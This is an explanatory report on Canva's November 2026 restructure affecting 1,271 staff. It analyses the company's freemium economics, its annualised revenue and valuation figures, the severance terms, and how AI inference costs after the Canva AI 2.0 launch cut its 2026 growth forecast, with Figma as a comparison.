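# Canva's layoffs of November 2026

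## Canva's business before the cuts

Canva is an Australian software company whose product lets people without design training make presentations, posters, social media graphics, videos and documents in a web browser. Its founders are Melanie Perkins, the chief executive; Cliff Obrecht, the chief operating officer, who is now her husband; and Cameron Adams, the chief product officer. Gordon (2026) reported in *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools* that more than 265 million people were using Canva each month in April 2026. In November 2026 the company announced a restructure that affects 22% of its staff. Hinchliffe (2026) noted in *Canva's AI reckoning is forcing Melanie Perkins to rethink the company* that Canva had avoided cuts on that scale until then.

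The company grew out of a school yearbook business. In 2007 Perkins was teaching design to fellow university students in Western Australia and found the available programs, such as Adobe InDesign, clunky and expensive, according to Hinchliffe (2022), *35-year-old Canva founder Melanie Perkins got rejected by 100 VCs*. Perkins and Obrecht started small with their first company, Fusion Books, which gave Australian schools a web-based tool for laying out yearbooks and, at its peak, published them for 400 high schools. When the couple sought money to expand into design in general, more than 100 investors turned them down. Blackbird Ventures, a new Sydney venture capital firm, became the first large backer. Investors also insisted on a co-founder who could build software, and Adams, a designer and programmer who had worked at Google, took that role. Some accounts date Canva to 2012 and others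 to 2013 because the founders set up the company in 2012 and launched the product in 2013, according to Canva's press page, *Key Company Information*.

Canva launched quietly, with about 500 people signing up on the first day and about 20,000 by the end of the month, Adams told First Round Review, a publication of the investment firm First Round Capital. Many of the keenest early users managed social media accounts for small businesses. They needed a steady supply of images but could not afford to hire a designer for each one. Start-up founders followed when Canva added presentations. Large organisations came last. Canva launched a version for them in May 2024, and by early 2026 its sales to businesses were running at more than US$500 million a year, Conrad reported in *‘We’re Still Only 1 Percent of the Way There’*, an article for the magazine Inc.

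### How a free product earned money

Canva sells software as a service (SaaS), which people use over the internet and usually pay for by subscription, rather than buying it once and installing it on a computer. A café owner, for example, might pay a monthly fee to design menus in a browser.

Most of Canva's users pay nothing. The free version includes the full set of editing tools, hundreds of thousands of templates and a library of free images. Canva Pro, the basic subscription, adds more than 100 million pictures, video clips and sounds, a tool that removes the background from a photograph, and a "Brand Kit" that stores a business's logo, colours and fonts. Another subscription extends those features to teams. Canva is free for schools, and nonprofit organisations get the team subscription free.

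This arrangement, known as "freemium", attracts people with a free product and turns some of them into paying customers. A parent searching the web for a Halloween poster, for example, may find one of the landing pages Canva has built for hundreds of such searches. The page leads into the editor, with a clear route to a finished poster. The parent shares the result, other people ask how it was made, and a few of them open accounts. Adams told First Round Review that only a minority of Canva's traffic came through marketing or other paid channels, so free users did much of the promotion for which other companies buy advertising. Some users later start paying because they want the background remover for work or a set of templates to share with colleagues. Adams added that personal users brought in less money than people who used Canva for their jobs.

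From October 2022 to the end of 2025, the share of Canva's monthly users who paid stayed between 11% and 12% as the company grew, with seven to eight free users for each paying one. In October 2022 Canva had 90 million monthly users, of whom 10 million paid, according to Hinchliffe. In August 2025 it had 240 million, of whom 27 million paid (Paoli, 2025, *Canva’s billionaire founders are minting overnight millionaires with employee share sale*). At the end of 2025 it had 265 million, of whom 31.2 million paid.

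A business can carry that many free users only if its marginal cost, the cost of serving one more user or one more request, is very low. When another teacher opens a free account and changes the wording on a ready-made poster, Canva has already paid for the editor and the template, so the extra expense is a little storage and data traffic. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI was supposed to power Canva’s next act*, quotes Derek Hernandez, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who called this near-zero marginal cost "a lot of software's secret sauce".

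At the end of 2025, Canva had revenue of about US$4 billion a year and 31.2 million paying users, or about US$128 per paying user. It also had seven and a half free users for each paying one. If, for illustration, a free user cost 10 US cents a year to serve, those seven and a half would cost 75 cents, less than 1% of the revenue from the paying user. If a free user cost US$5 a year instead, they would cost US$37.50, or 29%. Every wave of free sign-ups would then be a serious expense until some of the new users subscribed.

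AI features raise this cost. Training an AI model is a large expense, but it comes before anyone uses the model. After that, the model needs computing power to answer each request, and this recurring expense is the inference cost. Hernandez compared training to everything it takes to build a Ford pickup, and inference to the fuel and repairs needed to drive it. When Perkins previewed Canva's image generator in 2022, the sample request was a red panda riding a bicycle. Canva can show a stock photograph of a red panda again at almost no cost, but it pays for new computation each time a user generates one, including when the user dislikes the first result and asks again.

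The size of the bill depends partly on which model is used. Software companies usually rent frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, from the laboratories that built them. If a design program sends a customer's request to one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models, the program's maker pays the laboratory even if the customer pays nothing. Canva's April 2026 price list reflected this. Free users got its basic AI and a small number of credits for premium models. More expensive plans had larger allowances, up to a US$100-a-month tier that Obrecht described to Gordon as "almost all-you-can-eat".

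### Revenue in 2025

The US$4 billion usually given as Canva's 2025 revenue is an annualised rate, not the amount Canva received between January and December. Capital Brief's *‘Biggest transformation yet’* states that Canva closed the year at more than US$4 billion in annualised revenue, up by more than 40%. Conrad gives the same number as "annual recurring revenue", up from US$3.5 billion in October, and Mathur (2026), in *'Failure of their legal obligations'*, attributes the phrase "annualised revenue" to Canva. Gordon's article, which Fortune updated on the day of publication to include the figure, gives it as revenue "for 2025", which readers could easily mistake for the year's total.

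An annualised rate is the income of a short period, often a month, scaled up to a year. A company that earns US$333 million in December can report a rate of US$4 billion, even if it earned only US$240 million in January. A fast-growing company's rate at year-end is therefore higher than its actual income for the year. Canva's rate was US$3.3 billion in August 2025 and US$3.5 billion in October, and growth of 40% over the year would put it at around US$2.9 billion in December 2024. Interpolating between those rates suggests that Canva took in roughly US$3.3 billion during 2025. Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, puts recognised revenue for the year at US$3.5 billion and credits Canva's annual recap. That is plausible, but Conrad gives the same number for the October rate, and one may have been mistaken for the other.

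Conrad suggested to Adams that a jump in recurring revenue can simply reflect a good month. Adams replied that Canva watched its figures and forecasts closely, and pointed to seven profitable years in a row. Outsiders had little information to check this against. Four of the group's Australian companies missed the 30 April 2025 deadline for their 2024 accounts and lodged them on 27 March 2026, according to *Canva Group pays $792,000 in infringement notices* (2026) by ASIC, Australia's financial regulator. Those accounts do not cover Canva's worldwide operations. Mathur reports that they show revenue of US$2 billion in 2024 and continuing net losses.

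The losses in Canva's Australian accounts and the profits its founders described in interviews can both be accurate. According to Hinchliffe's 2022 profile, Canva had made a profit "on a free-cash-flow basis" every year since 2017. Free cash flow is the cash left after a company pays its running costs and investments. Net profit also subtracts expenses that use no cash, such as shares given to staff, so a company can have positive free cash flow and a net loss in the same year. The reported profit or loss also depends on which of the group's companies the accounts include. "Profitable" is Canva's own description, and the public accounts are not enough to confirm or refute it.

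### The US$42 billion valuation

Canva's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so they have no daily market price, and valuations of the company are based on either occasional private share sales or estimates. Canva has talked for some time about an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the general public, and Obrecht said in November 2025 that one was "probably imminent in the next couple of years".

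In August 2025, Canva let current and former employees sell some of their shares to investors, up to US$3 million each, at US$1,646.14 a share. Fidelity, which already owned part of the company, led the buyers, and J.P. Morgan's asset management arm joined as a new investor. The price valued the whole company at US$42 billion, which implies about 25.5 million shares in total. Bloomberg Law's *Canva Begins Share Sale at $42 Billion Valuation in Road to IPO* (2025) dates the launch to 20 August and compares the valuation with US$32 billion in 2024. Canva said in a public statement that investors wanted more shares than were on offer, as Paoli reported. This is some evidence that the price was not too high for those buyers, though most of the company's shares were not sold.

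Between share sales, investors have to report to their own backers what their holdings are worth, using estimates called valuation marks. Blackbird and another venture capital firm, Square Peg, had already raised their marks before the staff sale began, valuing Canva at US$42 billion, according to Startup Daily's *Canva gives itself a $65 billion valuation, closing in on Atlassian* (2025). The figure in that headline is in Australian dollars.

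A 2021 funding round valued Canva at US$40 billion. Technology shares then fell, and in 2022 three of its investors cut their estimates: Franklin Templeton by 59%, to roughly US$16 billion; T. Rowe Price by 44%, to roughly US$22 billion; and Blackbird by 36%, to roughly US$26 billion. Hinchliffe used Blackbird's figure because the firm had explained its reasoning in the most detail. The staff sale, at US$42 billion, is a firmer baseline for later changes than any of these estimates because buyers paid for shares at that valuation.

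Canva's valuation was unchanged in April 2026, when the company launched Canva AI 2.0, an agent-based version of its AI tools. Rick Baker of Blackbird, an early investor in Canva, wrote in *The same mission. A different mountain* (Baker, 2026) that the company was "now pulling away". Other investors were selling software shares because they feared competition from AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose products could increasingly make images and video. Shares in Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, had fallen by more than 30% in twelve months, and shares in Figma, another design software company, had lost almost 85% of their value since its IPO.

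Obrecht told Gordon that Canva's shares were still trading at the US$42 billion valuation. "We've fortunately avoided being hit by that SaaS apocalypse," he said. The comparison is somewhat favourable to Canva because it is a private company. Investors who lost faith in Adobe or Figma could sell on the exchange immediately and push the price down, whereas a private company's shares trade rarely and among few buyers, so a loss of confidence can take months to affect the price. Canva's revenue had also grown, so the US$42 billion valuation went from nearly 13 times annualised revenue at the time of the staff sale to about 10.5 times by the end of 2025. Even if the price had held, investors were paying roughly a sixth less for each dollar of Canva's sales.

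## What Canva announced on 4 November 2026

Canva announced the restructure in a message from Perkins to employees, which the company published on its website on Wednesday 4 November 2026. Perkins wrote that the changes would affect 1,271 people, or 22% of the company. Some will lose their jobs, some will change roles, and Canva will ask others to relocate. The title of Stan's (2026) report, *‘The hardest moment in our thirteen-year history’*, quotes Perkins's description of the news. Perkins also told employees she was "deeply sorry for the pain and disruption" ahead, according to *Canva cuts jobs in major restructure affecting 1,200 staff* (2026) in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine.

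Some reports date the announcement to 3 November because of the time difference between Australia and the United States. When Information Age published its article at 10:03 am on 4 November in Sydney, it was still 3 November in New York (6:03 pm) and San Francisco (3:03 pm). *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems*, from the American technology news site The Information, therefore says that Canva told staff on Tuesday, 3 November. Human Resources Director's *Canva job cuts affect 1,271 roles in first redundancy round* (2026) gives both dates, with 3 November at the top of the page and "today (4 November)" in the text.

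### How many people lose their jobs

Perkins did not say how many of the 1,271 would lose their jobs, as Bloomberg noted in *Canva announces layoffs, job changes for about 22% of workforce* (2026), published by The Straits Times. Canva would not confirm a number when Information Age asked. The figure of 1,271 is therefore an upper limit on job losses.

Several outlets nevertheless treated it as a count of job losses. Free Press Journal ran a story from the Indian news agency IANS under the title *Canva To Cut 1,271 Jobs, Around 22% Of Global Workforce* (2026), and Reuters also wrote that Canva would cut 1,271 jobs. Hinchliffe wrote that Canva had laid off about 1,200 people or asked them to relocate, which leaves out those who change roles. The number of job losses could be well below 1,271. If half of the affected staff lost their jobs, about 635 people would leave, or 11% of the workforce.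 If a quarter did, about 320 would leave, or between 5% and 6%.

The consequences also differ widely from person to person. Employees whose jobs are cut leave with a severance package. Those who change roles stay on, possibly with wider duties, since Canva is merging narrow specialist jobs into broader ones. Those asked to relocate must decide whether to move, which Perkins acknowledged was a big decision. Some will probably refuse, and they will lose their jobs if Canva has no work for them where they live.

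For that reason, Canva may not have known on 4 November how many people would eventually leave, but it very likely had a provisional figure. The total of 1,271 is so exact that managers had probably drawn up a list of names with a planned outcome for each. The company probably could have published a breakdown with a warning that it might change.

If 1,271 people are 22% of Canva's workforce, the total is about 5,780. The percentage is rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from 21.5% to 22.5%, which would put the total between about 5,650 and 5,910. Capital Brief gave a lower figure of "about 5,000" earlier in 2026. Canva may have hired in the months between, or the earlier figure may have been a loose estimate.

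### The reasons Perkins gave

Perkins described 2026 as Canva's "hardest year yet" and wrote that growth had slowed for the first time in a decade. *Canva to lay off workers, require return to offices* (Keys, 2026) quotes a passage from the staff note reminding employees that the company had told them about the slowdown earlier in the year.

Perkins also wrote that "new technology" was changing what people could make and how they made it, and that people now expected different things from software. Information Age remarked that the staff note did not refer directly to generative AI, which produces text, images or video on request. Perkins almost certainly meant AI, given how much of Canva's recent work had gone into AI features. The vaguer phrase matters because AI could lead a design company to cut jobs in several ways. Customers might make their posters with a chatbot and stop paying for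 Canva, the cost of running AI features might force the company to save elsewhere, or employees might get more done with AI tools, so that the company needed fewer of them.

Perkins's sentence is about customers and their expectations, which best fits the first of these explanations. The others came from journalists. Bloomberg mentioned the restructure alongside a wider trend of companies using AI to operate with fewer workers. The Information put "AI rollout problems" in its headline. Information Age wrote that it "understands" AI tools to be changing the skills Canva needs and how it builds teams, wording that journalists use for information from an unnamed source. Any of these explanations may be true, but Canva did not give them as reasons in the staff note.

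Perkins wrote that Canva had tried "many ways" in recent years to reduce complexity, and that she wanted people to spend more time building and less time "navigating how work gets done". Having staff in 37 countries had brought benefits and talent, she wrote, but had made it harder to get the right people together on a difficult problem. Her solution was to "refound" Canva around small teams that make their own decisions. Canva is merging its product, growth and platform teams, removing layers of management, basing more product work in Sydney and asking most hybrid staff to come into an office two to three days a week from January 2027.

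These complaints about complexity help explain parts of the restructure, such as cutting management layers and bringing teams together, but they explain less of its timing. A company with overlapping teams and staff in dozens of countries has these difficulties even in a good year. Canva had been working on them for some time, according to Perkins, whereas the slowdown in growth was new. She wrote that she had considered a wide range of alternatives over several months before concluding that "small changes won't be enough".

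### What departing employees receive

Everyone who leaves will receive at least six months' salary, "inclusive of statutory entitlements, regardless of location". Statutory entitlements are payments the law requires an employer to make when it ends someone's job. Because the six months include them, how much Canva pays beyond the legal minimum depends on each country's law.

For an employee who earns US$10,000 a month, six months' pay is US$60,000. If the employee works in a country that requires no severance pay, Canva pays the full amount by choice. If the law requires three months' pay, the employee still receives US$60,000, but Canva already owed half of it. If the employee has worked for the company for many years in a country with strong protections and has a legal right to eight months' pay, Canva owes US$80,000 in any case, and the promise of six months adds nothing. The words "at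 least" allow Canva to pay more but do not commit it to doing so.

The policy is therefore most generous to people with the weakest legal protection. It also gives colleagues in different countries a common minimum, which is simpler to explain than dozens of separate packages. Summaries that mention only "six months of severance", as Hinchliffe's does, can make Canva's own contribution look larger than it is. That contribution is smaller still if Canva counts pay for a notice period or unused holiday as an entitlement, as well as severance.

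*Human Resources Director*, citing *The Sydney Morning Herald*, reports that Canva will also extend healthcare for 12 months in places where it provides it. This benefit matters most in countries such as the United States, where many people get health insurance through their employer and can lose it along with their job.

Canva is also removing the one-year vesting "cliff" for departing employees, so that people who joined recently do not lose all the shares they have earned so far. Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares or share options that vest, meaning that employees earn them in instalments over several years. Many companies add a one-year cliff, under which employees receive the first year's worth at once on their first anniversary and get nothing if they leave before then.

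Suppose Canva promised a new employee 48 shares over four years, one for each month of work. If the employee left after nine months, they would get nothing under the cliff but would keep nine shares without it. Those shares would be worth about US$14,800 at the August 2025 sale price of US$1,646.14 each, although investors had lowered their estimates of Canva's value by November 2026. The employee might also have to wait for another staff share sale or an IPO to get the money. People who have worked at Canva for more than a year gain nothing from the cliff's removal because they have already passed it.

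The rest of the package is smaller. Departing staff can keep their company MacBooks, get help finding another job, and apply for US$10,000 grants from a new Canva Collective Fund to start their own ventures. Hinchliffe singled out the grants as the most unusual part of the offer. Even if all 1,271 affected staff left and received one, the grants would total US$12.7 million, or about 0.3% of Canva's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. A grant might cover a founder's modest expenses for a few months, but applicants are not guaranteed to get one.

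### Meetings and timetable

Perkins wrote that the immediate priority was to talk to the people directly affected. Each would receive a calendar invitation to an optional individual meeting with a senior leader from their part of the company to discuss next steps and the support available. Perkins wrote about the invitations in the future tense, which suggests that at least some employees learned of the restructure before they knew whether it affected them.

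People leaving Canva would keep access to their work email and Slack messaging accounts until the end of that week. The announcement came on a Wednesday, so they had until about Friday 6 November to say goodbye to colleagues and share contact details. Losing access to these accounts doesn't necessarily end a person's employment, since they may stay on the payroll through a notice period without working.

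Canva told staff that the timing of talks with affected employees would vary with local rules, Stan reported. Some countries require an employer to consult workers or their representatives before making a redundancy final, while others let it act almost at once, so two people with the same job on the same team but in different countries could wait very different lengths of time for a final answer.

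Perkins also called an all-staff meeting to discuss the changes, answer questions and explain the company's plans. Information Age dates the meeting to 10 November and Keys to 11 November. The time difference does not explain the later date, because Sydney is ahead of the United States and an American outlet converting the date would get the same day or an earlier one. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because Information Age also quotes Perkins on the purpose of the meeting. Both dates fall after the deadline for account access. Unless Canva made special arrangements, many of the laid-off staff could not have joined in the usual way, and the audience would have been mainly people who were staying.

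### Earlier job cuts

The restructure was Canva's first round of job cuts across the whole company. Canva had already made one group of employees redundant in 2025 and had reportedly cut jobs in another department in 2026. The Information described the restructure as Canva's first round of job cuts since its founding in 2013, and Human Resources Director called it the first redundancy round in the company's history, but both descriptions leave out these earlier cuts.

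The 2025 case involved technical writers, who produce guides and manuals for customers and other employees. Canva dismissed 10 of its 12, according to Startup Daily's *Generating your AI grave?*, which draws on reporting by the Australian Financial Review. Several of the writers said on LinkedIn that their jobs had ended in March. Employees who spoke anonymously said that they had followed Canva's instructions to use generative AI more, and that the company had told them its growing use of AI would not lead to layoffs.

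Canva, by contrast, said that it was changing how it produced documentation to suit the way its engineers worked, and that engineers would take over more of the writing with the help of "new tools". It did not tell staff that the redundancies were a result of AI. Both accounts could be true if the engineers use AI to draft manuals. In its statement, Canva did not specify whether the new tools used AI, and Perkins's reference to "new technology" in November 2026 was similarly unspecific.

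Canva had already cut more than 30 finance roles in 2026 before the November announcement, according to Information Age. Together with the technical writers, that makes a little over 40 jobs, or less than 1% of a workforce of about 5,800. Hinchliffe's statement that Canva had avoided a reduction "of this scale" is the most accurate of the three descriptions because it allows for these smaller cuts.

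In the downturn of early 2023, when many technology companies were laying off staff, Canva saved money by limiting recruitment. It told Burton (2023) that it was profitable for the sixth year in a row but could not hire everyone it would have liked to. Slower hiring spares existing employees, but it reduces costs only gradually and does little to change how a company is organised.

Employees had also worried about layoffs earlier in 2026, after Obrecht posted on Slack about Anthropic's pace of work. He linked to a social media post showing that Anthropic had shipped 73 releases in 52 days. "This is the new bar," he wrote, adding that Canva would not be competitive unless it worked at that speed, according to Capital Brief's *‘This is a new bar’*. He attached a screenshot that put Anthropic's headcount at roughly 2,300 to 2,500, about half of Canva's. Some employees took the comparison as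 a hint that Canva had too many people.

Obrecht deleted the message within hours, after staff complained, but discussion had already spread to Blind, a website where employees talk anonymously about their companies. Perkins posted her own message to reassure people that things were going well, and a spokesperson said that Canva had no plans for layoffs. That may have been true at the time, as Canva could have made the plans a few months later, particularly if its growth slowed. Perkins wrote in November only that the decision had followed "months of thinking". Even so, employees who remembered that reassurance, or the earlier one about AI, had reason to be wary of the next one.

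### Reactions to how Canva handled the layoffs

Much of the early public reaction was favourable. Hinchliffe reported that people across LinkedIn were praising Perkins for the candour of the staff note and for Canva's severance terms. She presented the note as an example of "humane" layoffs and commended Perkins for explaining where the company had gone off course. Hinchliffe, who profiled Perkins in 2022 and has followed her since, also wrote that the emotion in the note was real. In it, Perkins thanked departing employees at some length and told them that the decisions "do not diminish your talent".

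Praise on LinkedIn is limited evidence of how employees felt. People post there under their own names, where colleagues and future employers can see them, so an angry former employee has good reason to keep quiet. Discussion on Blind, where users are anonymous, had been much more anxious earlier in the year. Many of those who admired the staff note had probably never worked at Canva. They could judge its tone and the size of the severance package, but could not know whether managers had chosen fairly whom to dismiss or how they had behaved in the individual meetings.

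The praise for Perkins's candour also needs qualifying. She admitted that growth had slowed, took responsibility for the decision and apologised for the harm it would do, where many chief executives would have been more evasive. But she did not tell employees how many of them would lose their jobs, and she did not mention AI. Hinchliffe is more direct about AI than the staff note. She blames Canva's difficulties on the cost of the AI features that users now demand, and on how easily those users can make images with other companies' AI tools.

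## Why AI features raised Canva's costs and slowed its growth

The cost problem that Hinchliffe blames began with a popular product, Canva AI 2.0, which Canva launched on 16 April 2026 at its Canva Create event in Los Angeles. Canva had been adding AI tools since early 2023, but the earlier ones made one thing at a time, such as a picture or a set of slides. In the new version, users describe what they want in ordinary language, and AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) do the work. The agents can draw on a user's Gmail, Slack and Zoom accounts, remember how the user works, and update old designs when a business changes its branding.

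In April, Gordon gave the example of a user who has Canva search the web overnight for technology news, work out which stories are trending, make social media posts about them and schedule the posts. Such a job probably needs many calls to AI models to read the news pages, choose the stories, write the captions and produce the images. Every call has an inference cost, so one request to an agent can cost many times as much as asking Canva's older tools for a single picture.

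### From a popular launch to a slower rollout

Canva knew that the new tools would be expensive to run. Obrecht told Gordon at the launch that a company can pay for its users with investors' money for "only so long", and the price list already limited what free users could do. But Perkins told Osmonbekov by email in August that demand had "significantly exceeded" expectations and that Canva had to lower the cost of each task before it could offer the features widely. The company therefore slowed the rollout while it rebuilt the underlying system.

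The first part of the explanation, which covers the launch, the unexpected demand, the cost of each task and the decision to slow down, comes from Canva itself. Perkins gave few numbers and did not tell Osmonbekov how much use Canva had expected, how many people had access when it slowed the rollout, or how long the delay would last.

According to The Information, Obrecht said that free users had cost very little to serve before AI, but that the cost had since risen enough to change Canva's unit economics, meaning the revenue and expense that come with each user. *AI应用公司毛利故事遭遇首次"体检"*, an article by 董 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relays those remarks and adds that Canva's in-house models were not ready in time for the rollout, so the company had to rely on more expensive outside ones.

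Higher costs do not by themselves reduce revenue. On this account, Canva's revenue suffered because the company held back a product. *Figma, Canva Showing Growing Pains of AI Pivot*, published by The Information, reported that Canva had counted on the rollout to bring in paying users. Free users who have the feature may run out of AI credits halfway through a presentation and pay to finish it. This explanation is plausible, but neither Canva's executives nor the press reports have said how many upgrades the company expected or received, so the shortfall in upgrades is inferred from the lower forecast.

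Canva's executives told investors in early August that revenue would grow by 20% in 2026, The Information reported in *Canva Hits AI Speedbump on Costs, ChatGPT Competition*. The previous forecast was 30%. Osmonbekov said the forecast had been cut by a third, and Gary Tian, a finance professor at Macquarie University in Sydney, gave both percentages in *Question marks over valuation as Canva makes AI pivot* (Shilovsky, 2026). The Information also reported that more users had been turning to ChatGPT for things like posters, so AI costs may have been only one cause of Canva's slower growth.

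### The lower forecast in money

Canva's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (April to June) was US$921.9 million, up 25.2% from a year earlier but below the company's internal guidance, according to *Canva's backers cut $7.1bn as the AI bill comes due* (Dina, 2026), which draws on the Australian Financial Review. The article does not state the currency beside that figure, but it is almost certainly US dollars, because A$921.9 million would be only about US$655 million at the exchange rate implied elsewhere in the article, far too little for a company of Canva's size.

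Even in US dollars, four quarters at that level would total US$3.69 billion. That is less than the annualised rate of more than US$4 billion that Canva gave for the end of 2025, although the company had continued to grow. The two figures probably measure different things, since an annualised rate can include contracts that customers have signed but not yet begun to pay for.

The growth rates are just as hard to reconcile. Sacra's *Canva at $4B ARR growing 43% YoY* (2026) reports that annualised revenue rose from US$2.8 billion to US$4 billion during 2025, far faster than the 25.2% growth in the second quarter of 2026. Either growth fell sharply in the first half of 2026, or the annualised figures overstated growth in 2025.

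A slower rollout can explain only a small part of that gap. Canva AI 2.0 came out two weeks into the second quarter, and someone who subscribed in mid-May would have paid for only six weeks by the end of June. Canva's original forecast of 30% was already well below the growth it had reported for 2025. The AI costs better explain the further reduction from 30% to 20%.

Growth of 20% for 2026 also implies slower growth in the second half. Second-quarter revenue rose 25.2% to US$921.9 million, from about US$736 million in the second quarter of 2025. If revenue was then growing by around 40% a year, the total for 2025 was about US$3.1 billion, somewhat below both the US$3.3 billion implied by the annualised rates and Sacra's figure of US$3.5 billion. If the whole first half of 2026 grew at the second quarter's pace, the second half would need to grow by only about 16% for the year to reach 20%.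 If the first quarter grew by 30%, the second half would need only about 14%.

Growth would probably be even slower in the fourth quarter. If it fell steadily from 25% in the second quarter and averaged 16% over the second half, it would be about 13% by the fourth. Canva would then enter 2027 with record revenue but growing at about a third of the pace it reported for 2025.

Canva cut its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from 30% to 20%. This lowered its revenue forecast by US$310 million to US$350 million, depending on which estimate of 2025 revenue is right, or less than 8%.

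Lost upgrades could account for the US$330 million shortfall only if there were very many of them or if they were to expensive plans. At the average of US$128 a year, a user who subscribes at midyear brings in US$64 by December, so the shortfall would take more than five million missing subscribers. Canva had added only about 4.2 million between August and the end of 2025. On the US$100-a-month plan, however, 550,000 people subscribing for half a year would bring in the same amount. The old forecast may have included many customers moving to expensive AI plans. If it didn't, the slower rollout probably explains only part of the shortfall.

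### Cheaper tasks and a growing bill

Perkins told Osmonbekov that Canva had reduced the cost per task by nearly 90% since the April launch, and that Canva AI users were creating three times as many designs as with the previous version. Based on these figures, Canva's total bill seems to have shrunk. If a task cost 10 cents in April and 1 cent in August, three times as many tasks would cost 30% of the original amount.

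That sum is misleading because the figures have different baselines. The 90% reduction compares Canva AI 2.0 in August with the same product in April, while the tripling compares it with the older tools, whose cost per task is unknown. Tasks also differ from designs, since an agent may need several tasks to make one poster, and some tasks, such as searching the web, produce no design. It is also unclear whether the tripling refers to designs per user or to the total across all users.

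The table shows how the bill could grow even as the cost per task falls. Its numbers are invented, except for the 90% reduction in cost per task and the tripling of designs, which the example applies to each user.

| Stage | Users | Designs per user each month | Tasks per design | Cost per task | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Canva AI | 10 million | 2 | 1 | 1 cent | US$0.2 million |
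| Canva AI 2.0 in April, limited rollout | 1 million | 6 | 4 | 20 cents | US$4.8 million |
| Canva AI 2.0 in August, same users | 1 million | 6 | 4 | 2 cents | US$0.48 million |
| Canva AI 2.0 in August, wide rollout | 20 million | 6 | 4 | 2 cents | US$9.6 million |

In this example, Canva saves 90% of the April bill if the number of users stays at one million, but pays double that bill once 20 million people have access. A tenfold increase in tasks is enough to cancel the saving, which is easy to imagine at a company with 265 million monthly users. Each user in the example costs 48 cents a month in August, compared with 2 cents under the older tools.

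At 48 cents a month, a free user would cost Canva US$5.76 a year. Canva has seven and a half free users for each paying one, and if they all used the tools this heavily, they would together cost US$43 a year, a third of the revenue from the paying user. At April's price they would have cost US$432, more than three times that revenue. On these numbers, Canva could not have afforded to open the product to everyone in April, but perhaps could have in August.

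Canva's real position may be much better than this. Many free users may never use the AI tools, and credit limits restrict how much the others can use them. The first people to try a new feature are also often the keenest, so later users might make fewer designs each. But the saving Perkins described had not solved the problem by September, when *Canva's productivity push is starting to gain traction* (Gordon, 2026) reported that Canva was still struggling to keep AI costs manageable. The 90% figure is Canva's own, and without the total bill or the number of tasks, outsiders cannot work out how much money it saved.

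### Figma and the end of near-zero marginal cost

Figma, a public company that reports its results every quarter, had a similar problem. Its free-cash-flow margin (free cash flow as a percentage of revenue) fell from 27% in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second. Revenue grew by 48% in the second quarter, and Figma forecast 36% growth for the third. Hernandez, the PitchBook analyst, told Osmonbekov that Canva and Figma had "hit the same wall", which appeared as slower growth at Canva and a lower margin at Figma.

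Figma's *Prepared Remarks* (2026) for its August call with investors support part of this comparison. Praveer Melwani, the chief financial officer, said higher inference spending was the largest reason for the change in free cash flow from a year earlier. This does not show how much of the fall from 27% in the first quarter to 14% in the second came from AI. Some of that fall was seasonal, because Figma holds its annual user conference, Config, in the second quarter, and Melwani said its cost also reduced free cash flow.

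Although the forecasts look similar, Figma raised its full-year revenue outlook by US$40 million along with its 36% forecast, whereas Canva lowered its own outlook. Figma's growth had also accelerated for three quarters in a row. Its forecast may be cautious, since Melwani said that the company waits for trends to last before fully including them. Investors still disliked the forecast, and 董 reports that Figma's shares fell by about 15% in a day.

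Figma had already begun charging for heavy AI use. Since mid-March, each user's plan has included a limited number of AI credits, and customers can buy more when they run out. In the first full quarter under this system, Figma's gross margin rose 2.5 percentage points from the previous quarter, to 85%. Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, which for Figma include inference.

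The margin was still lower than a year earlier, however. Gross profit grew by 40% while revenue grew by 48%, which implies a gross margin of about 90% in the second quarter of 2025. AI had made Figma's software more expensive to provide, and the new charges had recovered some of the lost margin. Figma also still paid the full inference cost of several products in beta, or public testing, because it did not charge customers to use them. It left its forecast for operating profit unchanged despite the extra US$40 million of revenue, so it evidently expected to spend most of that money.

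Hernandez argues more broadly that inference costs are ending the near-zero marginal cost that made SaaS so profitable. A heavy user can now cost far more than a light one who pays the same subscription. Hernandez adds that customers want more capable software, which costs more to run with current technology.

One obvious objection is that AI costs are falling. By its own figures, Canva cut the cost of a task by nearly 90% in about four months. If it did so again, a task would cost about 1% of what it did in April, and the free user in the example would cost about 58 cents a year. The marginal cost of a fixed task, such as making a simple birthday card, could return to near zero quite soon.

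But software companies keep changing what they ask AI to do. Canva went from tools that made one picture to agents that can gather news and prepare a day's posts. If the next version needs ten times as much computing for each request, a 90% fall in the price of computing leaves the cost of each request unchanged. The first savings may also be the easiest to find. Figma, for example, uses different models for simple and complex requests, and a company can make that saving only once.

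Hernandez is therefore right about 2026, but the argument is weaker as a prediction. Figma's 85% gross margin shows that a software company can use AI heavily and still keep most of its revenue after direct costs if it charges for use. Canva is more exposed to AI costs because most of its users pay nothing, and tighter credit limits would make the free plan less attractive.

### Lower valuation marks and a later listing

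Two of Canva's longest-standing investors, the venture capital firms Blackbird and Airtree, cut their valuations of the company by 17% within two weeks of the news, from US$42 billion to US$34.9 billion, according to Dina's account of the Australian Financial Review's reporting. Canva's internal valuation, which is done independently, fell 20% over the year, from US$38.9 billion to US$31 billion. Shilovsky gives the earlier internal figure as US$40 billion, perhaps because of rounding or a different starting date.

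These figures are easy to compare incorrectly. Many reports gave the investors' reduction as A$10 billion, which equals US$7.1 billion. Sacra puts the 2025 share sale at US$65 billion, almost certainly by mistaking the Australian-dollar valuation for US dollars. Comparing that figure with US$31 billion would wrongly suggest that Canva had lost more than half its value. Comparing the internal mark of US$31 billion with the US$42 billion sale price also exaggerates the fall, because the internal mark was already below that price before the reduction.

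Dina gives the internal mark more weight than an ordinary estimate because it sets the price at which employees can sell their shares. But staff sold shares in August 2025 at the higher US$42 billion valuation, so the mark does not always determine what they receive. No sale has taken place at either of the new valuations. If the number of shares has not changed, a US$31 billion valuation is roughly US$1,215 a share. The departing employee's nine shares in the earlier example would then be worth about US$10,900 instead of US$14,800.

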